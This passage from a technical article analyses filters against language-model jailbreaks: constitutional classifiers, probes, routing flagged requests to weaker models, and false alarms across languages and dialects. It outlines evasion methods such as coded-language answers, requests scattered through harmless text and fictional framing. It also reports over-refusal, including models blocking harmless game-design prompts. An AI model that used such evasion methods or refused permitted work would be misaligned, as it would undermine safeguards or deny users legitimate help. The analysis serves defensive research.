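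Sharma and colleagues also rewrote the examples in many forms, including translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak. Using more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection. Mismatched generalization suggests the same remedy, but for the model itself instead of a separate classifier. In early experiments, they had fine-tuned the model on successful attacks, but the refusals did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from prose to code, which is further evidence that refusal training can leave gaps.

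The first version blocked attacks well. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants knew how the system was built, but in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of them got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the system also refused about 44% of normal traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable.

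A later version, limited to chemical weapons, was much more practical. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods the classifiers had not been trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

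These figures aren't directly comparable with those for perplexity filters, which apply to every subject. The classifiers cover one dangerous subject that is unrelated to most conversations, which helps keep false alarms rare. Still, the classifiers caught most attempts that used unfamiliar methods, while perplexity filters have repeatedly missed fluent jailbreaks.

The output classifiers did even better on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new methods changed the wording of the prompts but not necessarily the answers, which are all an output classifier reads. The new jailbreaks were also more likely to make the model answer badly, and such answers may look more suspicious to the classifier. The researchers did not test the two explanations separately. The first suggests that output classifiers have a practical advantage, because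 an attacker who disguises a request still needs a useful answer.

Attackers can disguise the answer too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past the earlier system by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in coded language. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This agrees with the earlier evidence that unusual prompts often produce worse answers, but the drop varied so much that a better attack might avoid most of it.

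### Reading the conversation and the activations

To catch disguised answers, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. A coded answer may look harmless by itself but not beside the request that set up the code. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, so they looked for ways to screen most traffic with less.

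The cheapest was a linear probe, which uses the activations that the protected model has already computed. At each token, it multiplies the activations x by learned weights w and adds the results to a constant:

z = w · x + b

A high value of z means the exchange looks harmful. The probe averages z over neighboring tokens so that one misleading token doesn't raise an alarm. Unlike the outlier detectors in the previous section, the probe was trained on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless, so a harmless conversation should not score high merely for being odd.

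In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier that reads the text. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Combining them worked better than using either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. The errors of the probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

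Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by having people attack them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Cost, relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
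| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, because testers found only one or two vulnerabilities, and one more would change the ranking. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

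Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier system. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the earlier system, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The 0.05% also includes refusals of any real attacks in the traffic, so the false-positive rate is probably a little lower.

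OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage checks only whether the content is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it is, a second check that uses more compute follows. None of these published designs relies on how improbable a prompt is. Some companies may still use perplexity as one signal among several, since they don't publish everything. Sharma and colleagues, for example, left out certain details to protect the system.

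### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A filter can send the requests it flags to another model instead of blocking them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it told users whenever this happened. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, but expected an answer from Opus to bother people much less than a refusal.

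A cheaper false alarm justifies a more sensitive filter. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, answering a harmful one costs H, and wrongly flagging a legitimate one costs C. Flagging is worthwhile when:

p · H > (1 − p) · C

If H is 1,000 times C, any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful is worth flagging. If sending the request to a weaker model inconveniences a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a refusal, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%. Jain and colleagues made a similar argument when they suggested paraphrasing suspicious prompts instead of blocking them.

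The calculation assumes that the older, weaker model prevents the harm, either by refusing or by being unable to help. This is plausible for advanced biology, where Anthropic considers Fable's extra ability the danger. It is less plausible for harmful requests that the older model can answer just as well, unless it is better at refusing them.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests in less than 5% of sessions at launch, but the company deliberately had the filter catch almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more detailed constitution and a retrained classifier later reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Developers can correct a content classifier this way, by describing the legitimate requests it should allow, but they can't do the same with a perplexity threshold because the score doesn't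 depend on what the text is about.

Routing also has drawbacks. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that a user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

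Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed the answer they get. Anthropic hid a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted some work on developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

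## Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector can classify almost every prompt correctly and still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 96% of the attacks but also flags 1% of the legitimate prompts. It flags 96 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts is an attack.

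### The cost of an alarm when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on the share of prompts that are attacks (a), the share of attacks caught (r) and the false-positive rate (f):

precision = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·f)

In a laboratory test where half the prompts are attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Its AUROC would be the same in the laboratory and in the service, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. So you can't tell much from a high AUROC about how many legitimate users a filter will flag by mistake.

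With 100 attacks in a million prompts, the false-positive rate must fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be correct. NVIDIA's test for gibberish at either end of a prompt comes fairly close, with a reported rate of 0.04%, but would still raise about 400 false alarms for 98 true ones. The strict threshold that Jain and colleagues used would flag about 63,000 legitimate prompts. The share of attacks here is an assumption, and precision improves quickly as attacks become more common. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, about half of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

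Precision is the chance that a flagged prompt is harmful, so it can be used as p in the previous section's rule for weighing missed attacks against false alarms. The first detector raises 104 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches, so it is worth using only if a missed attack is at least 104 times as bad as a false alarm.

Even that ratio overstates the filter's benefit if the model would have refused many of the attacks anyway. Luo and colleagues' filter blocked 35 attacks, but only four of them would have succeeded without it. If the same proportion held for the 96 attacks in the example, the filter would prevent about 11 harmful answers and raise 10,000 false alarms, so preventing one harmful answer would have to be worth more than 900 false alarms. That may be easy to justify for a filter that screens for help with biological weapons, but it isn't for one that screens for rude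 jokes.

Alon and Kamfonas similarly argued that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, the mix of prompts a service receives, and the model's own defenses. They also cited a warning about alarm fatigue, in which people see so many false alarms that they stop paying attention to alarms.

### Languages other than English

False alarms affect some users more than others. Boreiko and colleagues built their word-pair filter from a dataset that is officially in English only. The filter rejected one of 300 harmful requests in English. They then translated the requests into 12 other languages and counted how many the filter rejected.

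| Language | Requests rejected | Script | Researchers' grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Latin | Complex word forms |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Latin | Complex word forms |
| Polish | 52.3% | Latin | Complex word forms |
| Czech | 51.7% | Latin | Complex word forms |
| French | 37.7% | Latin | Simple word forms |
| German | 29.0% | Latin | Simple word forms |
| Spanish | 26.3% | Latin | Simple word forms |
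| Turkish | 17.3% | Latin | Complex word forms |
| Russian | 1.0% | Cyrillic | Complex word forms |
| English | 0.3% | Latin | Not grouped |
| Japanese | 0.3% | Japanese | Simple word forms |
| Korean | 0.0% | Korean | Simple word forms |
| Chinese | 0.0% | Chinese | Simple word forms |

The requests were harmful, so these aren't quite false-positive rates. But the requests contained no jailbreak, and the filter passed nearly all the English versions, so the language or the translation must have caused the rejections. The filter doesn't measure harm, so it would probably reject harmless Finnish requests about as often.

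Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences partly to word forms. A Finnish noun has about fifteen cases, so one word can carry information that English spreads over several. Each form is therefore rarer, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English splits it into fragments. On average, the filter rejected 41.8% of requests in the languages with complex word forms and 15.5% in the others.

Individual languages don't fit this explanation well. Russian has word forms about as complex as those of Polish and Czech, but the filter rejected only 1% of the Russian requests. It also rejected French requests more than twice as often as Turkish ones. The script predicts the results better. Apart from English, the filter rejected at least 17% of requests in every language with a Latin script and at most 1% in every other language. The average of 15.5% is misleading because it combines three European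 languages averaging 31% with three Asian languages near zero.

The way the filter handles missing word pairs could explain the role of script. It adds one to every count, and in the standard version of this method, a pair that never occurred in the data gets the probability:

P = 1 / (number of times the first token occurred + number of tokens in the vocabulary)

The tokenizer, taken from Llama 2, has 32,000 tokens. It splits Finnish words into fragments that are also common in English, but the fragments follow one another in an unfamiliar order. If a fragment occurred 100 million times, a pair that starts with it but never occurred gets a probability of about one in 100 million. A stretch of eight tokens with three such pairs, and the other four pairs at one in a thousand, has a perplexity of about 139,000, far above the threshold of 38,276.

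The filter penalizes a token much less if it never occurred in the English data. Any pair that starts with such a token has a probability of one in 32,000, so a stretch made entirely of these pairs has a perplexity of 32,000 and passes. The filter can therefore reject familiar fragments in an unfamiliar order while passing symbols that the data never contained. This is an inference from the formula. Some text in other languages also remained in the data, which would make common pairs in those languages more probable. If the inference is right, the low rejection rates for Chinese and Korean don't show that the filter can recognize normal text in those languages, and it might pass gibberish in their scripts too.

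Tokenizers can also affect perplexity by changing the number of tokens. A word with a total surprisal of 12 nats has a perplexity of about 163,000 as a single token. If the tokenizer splits it into four tokens, the average surprisal falls to 3 nats and the perplexity to about 20, even though the word is no more probable. Llama 2's tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into several bytes, so an unfamiliar script can produce long runs of fairly predictable tokens.

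The filter rejected 87 of 300 requests in German and one in English. That makes it hard to accept Boreiko and colleagues' description of the rejection rates as "relatively low" and their conclusion that the filter generalizes well to different languages. Longer prompts would be rejected more often, because a single improbable stretch is enough for rejection. If each part of a prompt had an independent chance of rejection, a German prompt five times as long would be rejected 82% of the time, compared with 1.5% in English. However, Boreiko and colleagues designed the filter mainly to compare attacks, and they do call for more balanced language data and better tokenizers.

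A high rejection rate also makes each alarm less informative. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack in both English and Finnish, the filter catches every attack, and the rates in the table apply to legitimate prompts. A flagged English prompt then has about a 1 in 31 chance of being an attack. For a flagged Finnish prompt, the chance is about 1 in 6,900, barely higher than the 1 in 10,000 for any Finnish prompt. By the cost rule, blocking the Finnish prompt makes sense only if a missed attack does at least about 6,900 times as much harm as a false alarm.

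The overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. If one prompt in a thousand were in Finnish and the rest in English, the filter's overall rate would rise from 0.30% to only 0.37%. An operator would hardly notice the change, even though the filter would block about two-thirds of the Finnish prompts.

### English that a filter finds improbable

Ordinary users of English also write improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in legitimate prompts of single words or short phrases, especially those containing non-English words, mathematical expressions, computer code, misspellings or irregular symbols. They did not report a separate false-positive rate for each kind. Many of the short prompts, such as a number or "more", make sense only as replies to earlier messages.

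Combining perplexity with length, as their classifier did, makes it less likely that someone who types a single misspelled word will be flagged. It may help less when someone pastes a long table of part numbers or several paragraphs that switch between languages, because such a prompt is both improbable and long, like a suffix attack.

NVIDIA's perplexity test for gibberish may wrongly flag a prompt that ends in a formula, because a formula can look like improbable text, and its perplexity test for long, predictable text may wrongly flag a long file of repetitive code. On the second test, the highest-scoring legitimate prompt in NVIDIA's data scored 3,419, about two and a half times as high as the highest-scoring jailbreak.

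Writing in a second language doesn't necessarily make text improbable. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors of AI-written text. Such detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing, whereas a filter for gibberish flags high perplexity. On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 exam essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

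When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the exam essays sound more like native speakers' writing, the essays' perplexity rose and their average false-positive rate fell to 12%. Simplifying the American essays had the opposite effect, raising their false-positive rate to 57%. In a separate comparison of 1,574 abstracts from a machine-learning conference, those by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review scores.

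A filter that flags high perplexity should therefore pass most careful prose of this kind. NVIDIA's test for long, predictable text might flag it, though neither NVIDIA nor Liang and colleagues checked. Essays and conference abstracts differ from chat messages, which people seldom edit. A learner's hurried question may contain misspellings that raise its perplexity, so someone whose essays are unusually predictable could still write unusually improbable chat messages.

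### Dialect

Some dialects are rare in the text used to train language models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. This rarity is a reason to expect higher perplexity for text in the dialect, but the percentages don't measure perplexity.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested how dialect affects filters that screen prompts for image generators. These filters were trained classifiers, not perplexity filters. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones from standard American English into five other varieties of English. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican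 English.

The researchers then tested whether the filter was reacting to unusual text in general. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the typos had changed each prompt as much as the dialect had, as measured by an embedding. For NSFW-T, the typos changed the false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, compared with 28 points for Chicano English. The filter therefore responded to features of particular dialects. A perplexity filter might well flag the typos and not the dialect, since misspellings raise perplexity.

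In Kim and colleagues' tests of a second filter, LatentGuard, typos raised the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 3.8%. For three of the five dialects, the typos caused more false alarms than the dialect did. These results don't support the paper's broad conclusion that generic unusualness has a negligible effect. A third filter, OpenAI's moderation service, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English and slightly fewer in most of the dialects.

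These rates may not apply to real speakers, because a language model wrote the dialect versions and may have exaggerated or misused dialect features. But research on text that people wrote shows a similar pattern for African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from the labels used for training.

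In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding dialect text to a filter's training data removed most of the difference in false-positive rates between standard English and other varieties. When they trained the filter on standard English alone, the difference averaged 11.5 percentage points. It disappeared when the training data contained all six varieties equally, and even 1% dialect text, roughly 40 prompts out of 4,150, reduced it to about 0.1 points. With 0.5%, the results varied greatly between training runs. However, the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have needed so few examples only because the model's dialect was so uniform.

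### Fiction and verse

Filters also make mistakes on fiction. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, tested how well AI models help design interactive stories and games. Claude Fable 5 blocked four of their harmless prompts as harmful cybersecurity content, even on repeated attempts. The prompts asked for puzzles, game rules and a story progression. An image model from OpenAI refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The benchmark wasn't designed to measure false-positive rates, so these individual cases don't show how often writers encounter the problem.

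These errors show that replacing a perplexity filter with a content classifier, the kind of filter Fable 5 uses, doesn't solve the problem for creative users. They don't show how a perplexity filter would treat fiction. Koenitz and colleagues got answers to some of the refused prompts by stating that the content was fictional, but a filter can't safely accept that statement from everyone, because fictional framing is also a common jailbreak method.

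The poetry experiments described earlier used harmful requests, so they don't show how often a filter would flag a harmless poem. Unexpected metaphors raise a poem's perplexity and refrains lower it, so a filter with a threshold set on ordinary instructions could flag one harmless poem and pass another.

### Classifiers for many languages

Classifiers trained on harmful and harmless prompts in many languages should avoid some of the errors that perplexity causes, but their mistakes are uneven too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on prompts in 46 languages. Their false-positive rates on a multilingual test were:

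| Language group | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% |

The group names are probably too broad. The reported averages match a public benchmark of 17 languages in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If the averages come from that benchmark, the high rates describe Hindi and Thai and may not apply to Bengali or Vietnamese.

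On the test used for the other language groups, the smaller classifier's false-positive rate for English was 22.1%, so most of the other groups were close to English or better. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead compares them with a 4.3% English rate from different benchmarks, which makes every other group look much worse. The 22.1% rate also suggests that the test contains many difficult harmless prompts, so rates in everyday use may be lower.

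Thin safety coverage doesn't explain the errors in Hindi and Thai, although the developers attribute them to it. They point out that harmful examples made up 29% of the training data for Indic languages and 30% for Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45% for English. But the shares were even lower for the European group (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), where the classifiers did much better. The cause may instead be the quality of the translations or how well the underlying model handles each language.

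*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that it only partly covers prompts that mix languages, such as Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each translated training example was in one language, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for mixed-language prompts. Many bilingual people routinely write this way, and a perplexity filter could also assign a low probability to the words where the language changes.

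A classifier can have a low false-positive rate in many languages because it flags very little. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing classifiers in 13 language settings, with prompts based on regional rules for AI. On prompts written as professional or administrative inquiries, nine of the classifiers wrongly flagged 2% or less of the harmless ones, but eight of those nine caught only 21% or less of the harmful ones. The ninth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, caught 72%, but the researchers supplied it with the relevant rule for each prompt. The other eight may have missed harmful prompts partly because those rules didn't match what they had learned to count as harmful.

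### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is a separate threshold for each language, set so that the same share of legitimate prompts passes in each. This treats legitimate users more equally but makes attacks easier to miss in some languages. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity averages 5 for normal English text, 8 for normal Finnish and 11 for gibberish, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold must be 8.09 for English and 11.09 for Finnish. The English filter would catch 99.8% of the gibberish and the Finnish one 46%.

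Attackers can choose their language, so they could use the one with the most lenient threshold. Keeping stricter thresholds for less common languages isn't safe either, because it assumes that models refuse less reliably in them, which isn't always true. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

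Each threshold also needs data. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 legitimate prompts with no false alarms. That many prompts may be hard to collect in a language that few of its users write in. The system must first identify the language, which is difficult for very short or mixed-language prompts and harder still for dialects. Users may also object to being classified by dialect.

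A reference model trained on many languages, dialects and programming languages would address the cause more directly, because it would assign more realistic probabilities to legitimate text. Measuring surprisal per character instead of per token would reduce the effect of tokenizers, but scores would still not be comparable across scripts, because a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. Scoring a message together with the earlier conversation would help with short replies such as "more".

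These changes make the filter slower, and it needs more compute than a table of word pairs. They also make more text look normal, including some attacks. For example, if the filter uses the conversation as context, a string that a user has already sent several times becomes predictable. No improvement in the reference model would help a perplexity filter catch fluent jailbreaks, so the changes help legitimate users more than they help detect attacks.

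Replacing the perplexity filter with a trained classifier can help catch fluent jailbreaks, but the classifier may not work equally well in every language. NVIDIA reports that false positives and false negatives each made up less than 1% of the examples used to evaluate its jailbreak classifier. However, it validated the classifier only on English prompts and warns that performance may differ on other inputs.

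A filter can also send a flagged prompt to a second check instead of blocking it. In the example at the start of this section, the first detector flagged 96 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate prompts. If a second check caught 90% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate prompts, it would leave 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. Precision would rise from about 1% to 46%, and the second check would examine only about 1% of the traffic. However, the filter would miss ten more attacks, and everyone flagged by the first detector would face a delay.

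This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests using the larger classifier to review borderline prompts from the smaller one, but both perform poorly in the same languages. On the multilingual test, the larger classifier flagged 61% of harmless prompts in the Indic group, so it would clear few of the smaller one's false alarms there. A second check trained on different data would probably help more. Even if that check were accurate, Finnish prompts would be delayed more often than English ones, because a filter like Boreiko and colleagues' would send most Finnish prompts for review and almost no English ones.

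People could review the flagged prompts instead. Reviewing the 10,000 alarms from every million prompts would take about 170 hours at one minute each, and employees would read thousands of private messages from people who had done nothing wrong. The reviewers would also need to know the languages and dialects that the filter flags most often. With only one real attack in about 105 alarms, there would be a serious risk that reviewers stop paying close attention.

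Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a flagged prompt, which avoids both refusing it and sending it to a human reviewer. How much a false alarm then harms the user depends on the request. Someone who asks for directions in an unusual dialect may get an equally good answer from the paraphrase, but finding a bug in a program or commenting on the meter of a poem requires the exact text.
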